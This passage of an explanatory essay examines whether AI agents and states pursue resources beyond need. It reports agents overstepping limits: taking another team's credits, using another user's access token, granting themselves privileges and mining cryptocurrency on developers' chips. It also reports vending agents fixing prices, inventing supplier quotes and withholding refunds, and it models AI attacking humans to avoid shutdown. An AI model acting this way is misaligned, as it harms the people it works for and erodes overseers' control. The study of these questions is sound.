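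In August 2026 Elon Musk described SpaceX factories on the Moon that would make Starmind satellites using robots delivered by Starship rockets (Loupia 2026, *Et maintenant, SpaceX veut construire des usines sur la Lune*). In September he predicted that industry on the Moon and Mars would more than double every year until it reached natural limits (Rochefort 2026, *Jusqu'à ce que l'on atteigne les limites naturelles*). None of these factories exists. In November SpaceX was still competing for a share of NASA's $10 billion in contracts for a lunar base, and Osmonbekov (2026, *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon*) describes lunar industry as the company's long-term vision.

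Engineers have demonstrated small parts of the process. In 2014 the first 3D printer on the International Space Station made a faceplate for its own print head. Since 2008, hobbyists on Earth have used a desktop printer called RepRap to make about half of its own parts, not counting nuts and bolts. Between 2021 and 2023 a NASA experiment called MOXIE made 122 grams of oxygen from Martian air. These devices all relied on motors, electronics and other components that people made in ordinary factories.

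A lunar factory's dependence on parts from Earth would limit how fast it could grow. If it could make 99% of its own mass, each tonne of imported chips and other parts would allow it to build 100 tonnes of equipment, which would greatly reduce launch costs. But like Carl Feynman's miniature machine shop, the factory could in the long run grow no faster than its outside supplies, which would come from chip plants and rockets on Earth.

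## Do present AI agents acquire resources beyond what their task needs?

An AI agent here is a language model that can use tools, such as a command line or an email account, and act over many steps without waiting for instructions. Agents already handle money and computing power, so researchers can now test part of the claim about a resource drive. They can put money or computers that an agent doesn't need within its reach and see whether it takes them.

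### What would count as evidence

An agent's behaviour counts as evidence only if the agent takes money, computing power or access that its task didn't call for, without anyone telling it to. A lot of bad behaviour fails this test. For example, *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 struggled to set up a server and then deleted the script that checked its work. The model cheated, but it gained no resources by doing so.

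The ability to acquire resources also differs from the tendency to do so. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) cites earlier benchmarks in which models acquired resources and set up computers after researchers had prompted or equipped them to do so. Those results show ability, but a test of tendency has to leave the choice to the model. The paper classifies the benchmark in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025) as measuring a mixture of ability and tendency.

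The amount an agent takes also matters. If an agent needs 500 more credits to finish its task and takes 500 without permission, it has broken a rule, but if it takes 5,000, it is hoarding. *Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of simulated communities of agents, similarly classes gathering more than short-term survival requires as power-seeking, and attacking someone for the minimum needed to stay alive as self-preservation. Omohundro and Bostrom predict that agents with open-ended goals would seek a surplus.

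### Office tasks with a forbidden shortcut

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave ten models seven office tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a team is about to run out of cloud-computing credits, and the agent can request more or take another team's. In another, the agent has to submit a job to a group of AI chips before a deadline and could use a higher-limit account that nobody assigned to it. Each model tried every task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs.

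The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of these, while GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 never took it. Some of the shortcuts, such as overriding a pause for maintenance, gain the agent no resource, so the 5.1% is not a rate of resource acquisition. The credits task was one of three that produced 73 of the 86 cases.

The conditions tell us more than the total. The table gives the number of runs with a shortcut, out of 210 for each condition.

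| Condition | Runs with a shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
| The same, but the agent knows someone is monitoring it | 6 |
| The same, but the task is critical | 4 |
| The same, but the rule is vague | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |

Making the shortcut useful, with permission held fixed, raised the number of runs that used it from 1 to 17. This is good evidence that the models took shortcuts mostly because the shortcuts helped. Telling the models that the task was critical made no difference.

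In the last condition, the agent must either fail the task or break the rule. In one such run, GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 500 credits short and moved exactly 500 from another team. It had no right to those credits, but it took no more than the task needed. GPT-5.5 reported the same shortfall and left the task unfinished.

Simple measures made the shortcut much less common. When the two Gemini models repeated three of the blocked tasks, they took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder of the policy cut this to 4 of 18, and so did a more specific rule or an official way to report being stuck. The experiment's main weakness is that its tasks are short, so agents have little reason to save up credits for later use.

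### Running a computer system

Azarm and colleagues looked for unprompted power-seeking by making seven models administrators of a Linux computer and giving each one ten tasks in a row. Each model went through the sequence ten times under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks. Another model judged whether the agent had done more than the task required, for instance by giving itself permanent administrator rights while creating an account for someone else.

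The judge flagged 51 tasks, and human reviewers agreed on 40, or 1.4% of all tasks. The separate score for resource acquisition averaged 0.87% before human review. GPT-5 mini scored highest at 3.7%, and xAI's Grok 4 Fast scored zero. The category also includes gathering unnecessary data and exploring the network, so the figure for money or computing power alone would be lower.

These scores may be more significant than they look. As a check, Azarm and colleagues explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges and expand its role. The judge detected this in all 40 sessions, but the model's score for resource acquisition was only 7.4%. GPT-5 mini scored about half as high without any encouragement.

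Power-seeking of all kinds was nearly nine times as common in tasks that took 16 to 20 steps as in those that took five or fewer (8.7% against 1.0%). This fits the pattern in the office tasks, where agents mostly overstepped once they were stuck. But an agent that takes 18 steps also has at least three times as many chances to overstep as one that takes five. In some of the longer cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro started work that nobody had assigned yet, which Azarm and colleagues attribute to confusion rather than ambition.

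### Starving agents on a grid

Masumori and Ikegami (2025) gave agents no task in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* They placed the agents on a grid where moving and waiting used energy, and an agent that ran out died. Agents could collect energy, share it, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt described these options but included no instruction about which to prefer.

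In the harshest version of the experiment, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83% of trials. When Masumori and Ikegami added a sentence telling the agents that they were players in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17% and Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, but Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked as often as before.

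Every percentage is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests six trials per model and prompt. If so, GPT-4o went from five attacks to one. A difference that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time even if the extra sentence had no effect. The prompt also told the agents that they could "attack and kill other agents" for energy, so they didn't come up with the idea themselves. All eight models are now well out of date.

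Attacks by starving agents are evidence about survival more than about a drive to acquire resources. The agents' behavior when food was abundant is more relevant, and it was mixed. Most GPT-4o mini agents reproduced as soon as they had the required 150 units, but a substantial minority saved far more first. GPT-4.1 mini agents settled down once they had enough energy, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring.

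### Vending machines and price cartels

The best-known tests involving money come from Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes its simulation, in which an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers who may try to cheat it. The agent starts with $500 and is scored on its final bank balance. The record has risen quickly. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports an average of $8,018 for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with $5,478 for the previous leader, Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Opus 5 reached $11,182 in July 2026.

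An agent that accumulates money here is following its instructions, so its balance is not evidence of a drive to acquire resources. The relevant evidence is what else the agents acquire along the way and who loses as a result. Andon Labs studies this in a competitive version, where several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. Futurism reported that Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in this version.

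Later models have not improved steadily. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 formed fewer cartels than earlier models. Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing in five runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 accepted such offers, but GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With samples that small, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in ten even if the two models were equally likely to collude.

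Fable 5 also planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, which it called "a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". This is closer to what Omohundro and Bostrom described, because nobody had asked the agent to gain control over its rivals, and the plan treated that control as a means to profit. Fable 5 still finished behind both competitors.

Claude Opus 5 met GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to TechFeed, GPT-5.6 Sol won with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Anthropic had recently described Opus 5 as the least deceptive of its recent models. In the simulation, as TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) recounts, it invented rival quotes to get better prices from suppliers and broke 11 truces with other agents, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and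 one for Kimi K3. (Customers may have gained from that, if the truces were meant to keep prices up.)

The refunds are stronger evidence. Over six runs, Opus 5 refunded customers a total of $8.54, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655. Paying as much as GPT-5.6 Sol would have cost Opus 5 about $108 more per run, or 1.5% of its final balance. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that it could ignore refund emails because it saw no clear penalty. Bostrom expects an agent with an open-ended goal to take even gains this small.

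Andon Labs removed most of the reasons for restraint, which weakens this evidence. Each agent's mission was to make more money than the others, and every complaint to management got the same automatic reply and no action. Fable 5 also recognised that its customers were simulated and gave this as a reason for not paying one of them. Bankrupting friends at Monopoly doesn't show that a person would do so in real life, but we don't know how far this comparison holds for models.

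### Sharing and restraint

Agents may keep prices high without an explicit cartel. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez had pairs of agents repeatedly set prices under three kinds of supervision. A supervisor with a veto brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices down to the competitive level, but GPT-5.4 mini's prices stayed above it under all three kinds of supervision.

Other groups of agents have given up something they could have fought over. In a study by Anthropic, several copies of Claude Mythos 5 received conflicting orders about a shared codebase. As quoted in the forum post *patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, the agents hold a tournament to see whose version performs best, and the losers "gracefully concede codebase ownership" to the winner. Other groups in the study were less orderly. According to the headline of Slashdot's *Anthropic Discovers AI Agents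 Given Conflicting Instructions*, the agents soon tried to sabotage each other. The study covered six Claude models, of which Mythos 5 coordinated best.

The forum post leaves open whether the concession emerged by itself or whether Anthropic had trained its models to cooperate. This hardly matters for predicting what Mythos 5 will do, but it matters a lot for the theory, because cooperation that developers have to train in is one of the ways to counteract a drive. There is still little evidence on groups of agents, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* criticizes current evaluations for not measuring what groups can do or tend to do.

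### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

One incident outside a designed test involved ROME, an agent trained by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. The team reports in *Let It Flow* (2025) that early one morning, the company's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. The team first suspected an intruder or a badly configured network. But the violations recurred, at times when the agent was running code, and the team found from the logs that the agent itself had started the actions behind them.

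One AI agent tried to reach parts of its developers' internal network, opened a connection to an outside computer, and used some of the developers' AI chips to mine cryptocurrency. It had not been told to do any of this, and its tasks did not require it. The developers responded by building training examples in which an agent has similar opportunities and acts safely.

The headline of Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) slightly overstates the developers' account. They describe the agent overstepping the limits of its test environment, but not a copy of the model leaving the company's servers.

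ROME is the case here that best fits the definition of evidence, because the agent took computing power its task didn't require and used it to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. It is also the hardest case to interpret. The developers call the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of training, but cryptocurrency would help with a programming exercise only if the agent could spend it on something useful. They report no attempt to spend it, and they don't say how much the agent mined, who would have received it, or what reasoning preceded the mining. Without those details, we can't tell whether the agent was planning to acquire money or repeating behaviour it had learned from examples of people misusing servers.

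In a smaller incident, researchers testing Claude Opus 4.6 asked it to submit a change to a code repository without giving it the necessary login. The model found another user's access token and used it instead of asking. Like GLM-5.1 with its 500 credits, it took what the task needed, regardless of whether it had permission.

### Why the agents do it

If agents have learned to treat resources as a means to an end, they should take more when it helps and stop when it doesn't. Results from the office tasks support this. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had AI models review the 86 positive cases, and the models confirmed that 83 were shortcuts taken to complete the task. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the official procedure first, and in 78 it explained how the shortcut helped with the task.

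Imitation better explains the starving agents' behaviour. Stories about people in desperate situations are common in the text that models learn from, and one of the agents announced its attack with "No hard feelings". If a model is acting out a scene, changing the wording should change its behaviour even when the payoffs stay the same, and a single sentence about a game did seem to change GPT-4o's behaviour. But imitation doesn't explain everything, because mentioning existential stakes in the office tasks had almost no effect.

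The vending agents pursue money because they were told to, but models with the same instructions went about it very differently. GPT-5.5 refused to join any cartel, and GPT-5.6 Sol paid refunds and still won. Opus 5's tendency to keep customers' money must therefore come partly from its training.

Some cases also result from faults in the tests. Human reviewers rejected 11 of the judge's 51 findings in the Linux experiment, and three of the 86 shortcuts in the office tasks seem to be scoring errors. A model that identifies a task as a simulation may behave worse because nobody gets hurt, or better because someone may be checking. Models clearly mentioned a test in only 11 of the 1,680 office-task transcripts, though a model could treat a task as a test without mentioning it.

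### What this adds to the philosophers' dispute

The results give some support to a mild form of Thorstad's second claim, that a wide range of agents would pursue resources. Several 2026 models will take credits, access or customers' money without permission when it helps them reach the goal they were given. His third claim, about agents that pursue resources until people lose control, remains untested, since the amounts are tiny and most agents stopped at what the task needed. The results also weaken his use of chatbots' statements about harmful plans as evidence. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but considered it again later in the same run.

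The low rates don't refute Omohundro's claim either, since AI companies train their models to respect rules and other people's property, and that training may counteract the drive. GPT-5.5's clean record in the office tasks could mean that it has no such tendency or that its training suppresses one. Its true rate may also be above zero, because zero cases in 168 runs are compatible with a rate of nearly 2%. At that rate, an agent that handled a thousand such tasks a day would take a forbidden shortcut nearly 20 times a day.

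A better experiment would give agents enough for their task and leave a surplus within reach. Suppose an agent needs ten hours on one AI chip to train a small model, and has been given those ten hours. Another team has 90 idle chip-hours, and nothing would stop the agent from using them. Researchers would measure how many of the 90 it takes, and could then change one feature of the experiment at a time.

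| Explanation | Change to make | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Learned means to an end | Make the extra hours useless for the task | The agent stops taking them |
| Imitation of stories | Describe the same situation in dry technical language | The agent takes far fewer |
| Obedience to the prompt | Replace "get the best result you can" with a fixed target | The agent stops at the target |
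| Fault of the test | Use a real system that the agent believes is real | The behaviour largely disappears |

With the third change alone, researchers would struggle to tell whether an agent takes extra hours out of obedience or because it has learned to use them as a means to an end, since a fixed target also makes those hours less useful. They would need a version in which spare hours slightly raise the chance of meeting the target, as extra checks do for Bostrom's 32 paperclips. An agent that still takes the hours is seeking a surplus for the sake of a modest goal. The tendency would have to appear with many unrelated goals to be convergent. To learn whether training suppresses it, developers would have to run the same tests on versions of their models from before the safety training.

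Rare behaviour takes many runs to measure. Distinguishing a 2% rate from an 8% rate takes about 200 runs per condition, roughly the number in the office tasks, and distinguishing 1% from 2% takes about 2,300. Short tasks are cheap enough for this. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues estimate that repeating all 1,680 of their runs would cost about $300. But hoarding makes most sense for an agent with a long future, and long tests cost much more. One simulated year of the vending business takes 60 to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write), so a few thousand runs would be a major expense.

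## Would competition push AI systems and states to expand?

The simulated vending-machine agents that fixed prices and broke truces had competitors. Competition could make AI systems, firms and states expand further than they would without it, because a rival might take whatever they leave. Those that hold back could end up with a tiny share of the total.

### How Omohundro expects an AI to treat rivals

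If the chess robot wanted someone else's server, it could use any of the methods on Omohundro's list: buy the server, trick the owner into handing it over, break in and run its own programs, take control of the owner, or kill the owner. It would compare these methods only by the resources each would take and how likely each was to succeed. Omohundro also expects such systems to gather information by trading, spying and breaking in, and to spread copies of themselves so that no single attack destroys them all.

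Some conflicts could end before one side is destroyed. Omohundro thinks a defeated system would accept changes that preserved some of its goals if the alternative was destruction. A very poor system might even accept payment to add a company's products to its goals.

He expects these systems to hurry to reach each region before anyone else because of the first-mover advantage. Suppose two AIs can reach an unclaimed ore deposit worth 100. Mining it now costs 40, but in five years better machines will cut that to 20. If both wait and split the deposit and the mining cost, each gains 40. If one goes now while the other waits, it gains 60 and the other gets nothing. If both go now, each spends 40 for an even chance of the deposit, an expected gain of only 10. Each AI does better by going now whatever the other does, so both go now and expect to gain less than if both had waited.

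The advantage of arriving first depends on being able to keep the claim. It would be much smaller if a latecomer could easily take a mine by force. There is also little reason to race for a resource that nobody will run short of for decades.

### When trade pays better than force

Benson-Tilsen and Soares were partly answering writers who expected capable AIs to behave well out of self-interest. One of them, Waser, had argued that cooperation and trade are convergent instrumental goals too. Another, Hall, thought that powerful AIs would act ethically because of what they could gain from trade. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that this would last only while trade gained the AI more than force. If trade yields T, and seizing resources worth V costs C and succeeds with probability p, an agent indifferent to its trading partners trades when

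T > p × V − C.

The table applies this to an agent that can gain 30 by trading or try to seize 100.

| Chance that seizure succeeds | Cost of trying | Expected gain from seizure | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 20 | Trade |
| 60% | 10 | 50 | Seize |
| 95% | 40 | 55 | Seize |
| 95% | 10 | 85 | Seize |

In this example, either a less costly attack or a more reliable one is enough to end the trading. To deter the agent in the last row, its victims would have to raise the cost of an attack from 10 to more than 65, for instance by threatening retaliation.

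The agent also has to count the trade it would lose later. If trade yields 30 every year, three years of it are worth 90, more than the 85 from the most favourable attack. Fast growth weakens this incentive for peace. When resources double every year, 30 received next year is worth only 15 today, and 30 a year forever is worth only 60, so the agent in the last row would attack. Peace becomes the better choice again if the gains from trade also double every year, because each year's trade is then worth 30 today.

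Hall's argument relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI can complete 100 designs or 10 repairs in an hour, and a person can complete 1 design or 5 repairs. The AI gives up ten designs for each repair it does, while the person gives up only a fifth of a design. If the person does one repair for the AI in exchange for two designs, both gain.

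This shows that trading with the person is better for the AI than ignoring them, but not that it is better than taking the land and electricity the person uses. If those could support a machine that does 50 repairs an hour, an indifferent AI might prefer the machine.

### Bargaining and property rights

War destroys resources, which gives both sides a reason to settle. Suppose two sides dispute resources worth 100. If they fight, each has an even chance of taking everything, but each loses 10 whether or not it wins. Each side can expect 40 from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives each of them more than that. The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why rational states ever fight when such a settlement exists. One of his answers was that the balance of power may be about to shift.

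Suppose two sides with equal output dispute resources worth 100, and a war would leave each side 10 worse off. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined output. If one side's output doubles every year while the other's stays the same, the growing side would win 80% of the time after two years. It would then expect 70 from a war, so it would concede at most 30. The other side can expect 40 by fighting now, so it may attack unless it trusts the growing side not to use its later strength. People who own a fast-improving AI could face the same choice between acting against it early and trusting it.

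In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) model this conflict as a game between humans and an AI with somewhat different goals. The AI is roughly as capable as people, so either side might win. The humans can "attack" by shutting the AI down or reprogramming it, which its owners have reason to do if a replacement would serve them better.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
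|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The humans and the AI each do better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each.

Salib and Goldstein find that a law against arbitrarily shutting AIs down would work as a remedy only for some payoffs. If penalties moved 1,500 from humans to the AI whenever humans exploited it, the AI would do better by obeying than by rebelling. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the AI would need more than 1,000 to keep it from rebelling. That would leave humans with less than the 3,000 they could have by leaving it alone, so no transfer would satisfy both sides. Humans might also repeal the law once it became expensive.

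Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue, as companies can. A court couldn't enforce an agreement between humans and AIs not to destroy each other, because the victim might not survive to sue, but it could enforce small deals, such as trading computing time for a new medicine. Each deal leaves both parties better off and makes peace more valuable.

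In their game, if peace brings each side more than 2,000 in extra gains from trade, neither has a reason to attack a peaceful partner. However, a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking. With gains of 3,000, a side should keep the peace only if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that the other will too. With gains of 7,000, a one-in-six chance is enough. Trade therefore reduces the trust that peace requires, and a well-established law could help to create that trust.

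Salib and Goldstein exclude AIs that could reliably overpower humanity, since these might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make much the same distinction. The two papers mainly differ over whether AIs with that power or those without it matter most. An AI whose industrial base doubled every year might not remain in the weaker group for long. If its base started out equal to everyone else's and theirs didn't grow, it could have 16 times as much as they did after four years.

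Property rights would also let an AI expand without attacking anyone. It could pay for everything it used, reinvest all its profits and eventually own most of the economy.

### Why a few expanders could end up with most resources

Suppose 1% of an economy belongs to AI systems that reinvest everything and double their holdings every year, while the other 99% grows at 3% a year. The AI systems would hold half the economy after seven years and 88% after ten. This is the selection argument. Even if nearly all agents sought no more resources, the few that did could end up holding most of them, which makes sceptics' doubts about how many agents would pursue resources less reassuring.

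The argument is much weaker when growth rates differ only slightly. If the other 99% grew at 0.64 a year instead of 0.69, the expanders' share would rise from 1% to only 1.6% in ten years, and it would take about 92 years to reach half. Energy use on Earth can probably double only six to ten more times. Selection on Earth would therefore penalise those who hardly grow at all, but it would have little effect on those who spend a small part of their output on other things.

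Competition has more time and room in space. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Hanson (1998) considers colonists who send "seeds" to "oases" such as stars, build a colony at each one and launch more seeds. In his scenario, nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, and colonists differ in what they value. Eventually, the colonists at the front will be the descendants of those who travelled fastest, whatever most of the original colonists wanted.

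Hanson concludes that on average only one of the seeds launched from each oasis at the front would survive to found a colony. If two survived, a colony could trade some of that growth for speed, perhaps by launching fewer but faster seeds, and its descendants would pull ahead. Colonies would keep making this trade until they had no spare growth left. In his model, colonists also devote a lot of resources to making seeds harder to destroy. A million seeds that penetrate dust twice as well are as effective as a trillion ordinary ones, because halving the exponent in the formula for losses reduces the number of launches needed to its square root.

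Colonists at the front would therefore use resources mainly to reach the next oasis. Those who fell behind would hurry to catch up and might leave much of the material around them unused.

### Replies to the selection argument

Hanson's conclusion holds only if colonists act independently for many generations. He wrote in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate "during a crucial era". That era would probably come early, while everyone who could launch a probe still lived near the Sun, where others could stop them. A probe that had already left at a large fraction of the speed of light would be hard to overtake.

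Another reply is that selection acts over generations. *Space races*, published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that evolutionary pressure has more influence when colonists move in many short steps. Armstrong and Sandberg's long-range plan needs only two or three generations of probes. But they didn't design it for maximum speed, and *Space races* acknowledges that competition among colonists might lead to a different strategy.

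Patient systems can also expand. A system that wants to make people happy and one that wants paperclips could gather resources in exactly the same way and differ only in how they finally use them. Carlsmith's *Can goodness compete?* (2025), the transcript of a talk, calls this the strategy-stealing assumption, a term from an essay by Paul Christiano. Instructions for the final use would add almost nothing to a probe's mass. If the assumption holds, selection would favour saving resources, but it wouldn't favour one final goal over another.

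Carlsmith thinks this assumption may fail in important ways. Some agents might be willing to lie or steal while others refused. An agent that cared about people would have to protect them, which would be a vulnerability its rival didn't have. Less cautious agents might also act sooner, even if they later made mistakes by their own standards.

His hardest case is "locust-like" values, which favour growing and consuming resources as fast as possible for their own sake. Suppose that burning a whole galaxy would let its owner reach the next one 1% faster. A paperclip maker would usually prefer to keep the galaxy as raw material, so it would agree with its rivals that nobody should burn one. An agent with locust-like values would refuse because it wants to burn galaxies. Agreements can therefore prevent races in which everyone would prefer to go slower, but they can't satisfy agents that value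 the race itself.

How much the locusts could take depends partly on whether defence takes fewer resources than attack. A commenter on a forum copy of Carlsmith's talk thinks there is about an 80% chance that it does in space, and so estimates that unrestrained locusts would destroy about 20% of the future's value in expectation. This assumes that locusts would take nearly everything if attack were easier and very little otherwise. But easier defence protects only places that someone already holds, so it could intensify the race for empty ones.

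Carlsmith proposes stopping people from creating locust-like agents, or at least preventing such agents from becoming powerful. He finds this frightening too, because anyone with enough control to do it could also impose a tyranny or end discovery. He still thinks the best futures would require a good deal of such control.

### Why firms and states might not hold back

Firms can end up racing even if they fear the results. *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) describes a game in which several players develop a technology that might destroy them all but gives the most reckless developer a large advantage. The players act recklessly even when they value winning much less than they fear destruction.

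Competition can give firms a reason to drop safeguards. Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth 1, and an accident would cause each of them a loss of 10. If they are equally careful, each has an even chance of winning. If one firm drops a safeguard, it becomes certain to win, but the risk of an accident rises by one percentage point. On average, that firm gains 0.5 from the better odds and loses 0.1 from the extra risk, and its rival then has the same reason to drop a safeguard. The incentive would be much weaker if second place were also valuable, or if the safeguard hardly slowed development.

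Binder believes that states would face a similar problem with automated industry. If the United States refused to build it and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. If both refused, they would still have to stop every other country from importing or developing the robots and AI. Binder expects that some country would build it, because the incentive would never go away: any country that did so could be vastly richer within a few years.

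This argument is stronger the more countries could build such an industry, and weaker the more strongly others discouraged them. Suppose 30 countries could do it, and each independently had a 5% chance of starting in any given year. The chance that at least one started within a year would be 79%. If inspections and the threat of sanctions cut each country's chance to 0.1%, that combined chance would be 3% over one year and 26% over ten. Countries could then hold back for a while, but this would require constant enforcement.

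A country that refuses to expand its automated economy also risks military weakness. Binder notes that an automated economy would need no workers to make its weapons and few soldiers to use them, so a small country with many machines could have more firepower than a populous one without them. A government that did not care about wealth might still build the machines because it feared its neighbours.

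### Could one country outgrow the rest?

If output doubles every year, a two-year head start gives a country four times its rival's output. The ratio stays at four as long as both keep growing at that rate, but the absolute gap doubles every year.

The ratio increases if growth speeds up as factories improve. The last column of the table shows the case where the first doubling takes a year and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before.

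| Years since the leader started | Leader's advantage if output doubles every year | Leader's advantage if each doubling is 20% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times | 5 times |
| 3 | 4 times | 9 times |
| 4 | 4 times | 30 times |

The lead can also shrink. If a leader with four times the follower's output reinvested only half its output and doubled every 20 months, a follower that doubled every year would catch up in about five years. A follower could also catch up if the leader ran out of land, but not necessarily if the limit was waste heat. Waste heat warms the whole planet, so a leader with four times the output could produce four-fifths of the heat the climate could bear, leaving one-fifth for the follower.

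In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considers a stronger form of accelerating growth, in which an economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its size. Under this assumption, a trading bloc that starts out larger could come to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone. If one bloc starts with 60% of world output and another with 40%, and they don't trade or share technology with each other, the larger bloc's share reaches 86% by the time it has grown tenfold and 98% by the time it has grown a hundredfold.

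Trade makes it harder for a single country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could form a larger trading bloc and outgrow it. The United States would first need to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would go from 25% to 73%, close to Davidson's estimate of 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

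No country makes everything it needs, so a leading country that stopped trading would have to recreate industries such as ASML's chip lithography business. Davidson imagines that its output might temporarily fall to a third of its previous level. He thinks a country might accept that, because an economy that doubled every year or faster would soon recover.

Forethought considers the spread of technology a more serious obstacle to the leading country outgrowing the rest. Followers can copy what the leader had to invent, spies can steal designs, and buyers can take robots apart to learn how they work. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. Their AIs might then help German factories build the first advanced robots in Germany. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only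 if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

A commenter on a forum copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects fewer leaks once AIs do all the sensitive research, since no human employee would know the secrets. The commenter thinks even a small country could then outgrow the rest if it had a large enough head start and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. These conditions would be hard to meet, because other countries would see what was happening and might prefer to act while they were still stronger.

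A single company would find it even harder to outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson supposes that a company acquires $1 trillion of machines and factories and has nine months before rivals match its AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion in those nine months. If it doubled every year, as Binder calculates for existing technology, it would reach only about $1.7 trillion.

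Claiming resources in space could make a temporary lead permanent. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output would get 60% of the solar system's resources or nearly all of them. Either way, a rival that later caught up in technology would find much of the sunlight and material already taken.

How much a larger economy would help in a war depends on why it is larger. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and William MacAskill discuss the idea that having twice a rival's output could mean a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. Countries have recently taken about 30 years to double their output, so the comparison makes sense if the extra output comes from better technology. But the economy Binder describes can grow without new inventions. A country with four times as many factories of the same kind could make four times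 as many drones, but the drones wouldn't be a generation more advanced.

### When restraint has worked

States have sometimes agreed to limit a competition that each had reason to join. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed to cap their battleship fleets and to stop building new battleships for ten years. They scrapped existing ships and abandoned others under construction. The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so the navies competed in cruisers instead. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

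Restraint over nuclear weapons has lasted longer. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. Many others could have built them and didn't, partly because of alliances, inspections and the threat of sanctions. South Africa dismantled the bombs it had made. This is evidence against the assumption that every country that can gain an advantage will do so. It is weaker evidence about robots, because bombs earn their owners no money and the early nuclear powers never gave theirs up.

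A bloc of leading countries might also restrain itself for fear that some of its members would later outgrow the others. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might prefer a rule that nobody may outgrow the rest. Davidson doubts that this fear would stop a bloc united by ideology, or a single government that can keep its own country from splitting.

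Slow growth at the start would help inspectors. Suppose a country secretly built an automated sector one-thousandth the size of its rival's economy. If the sector doubled every year while the rival's economy stood still, it would take ten years to catch up, and by then its power stations would be very hard to hide. Inspectors could miss it for several years and still have time to act. If it doubled every month, they would have ten months to find it and act. An agreement to limit expansion would therefore be much easier to enforce before anyone had machines that could multiply that fast.

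### What would settle the dispute

Researchers could test the trade-or-seize condition by letting AI agents choose between trading for resources and seizing them, while varying the chance that seizure succeeds and the resources it uses up. An agent that switched to force whenever it expected to gain more that way would be behaving as Benson-Tilsen and Soares predict. One that kept trading when it had a 95% chance of taking everything would have some other reason for restraint. The researchers could then run many rounds in which successful agents received more resources, and see whether the restrained agents kept their share.

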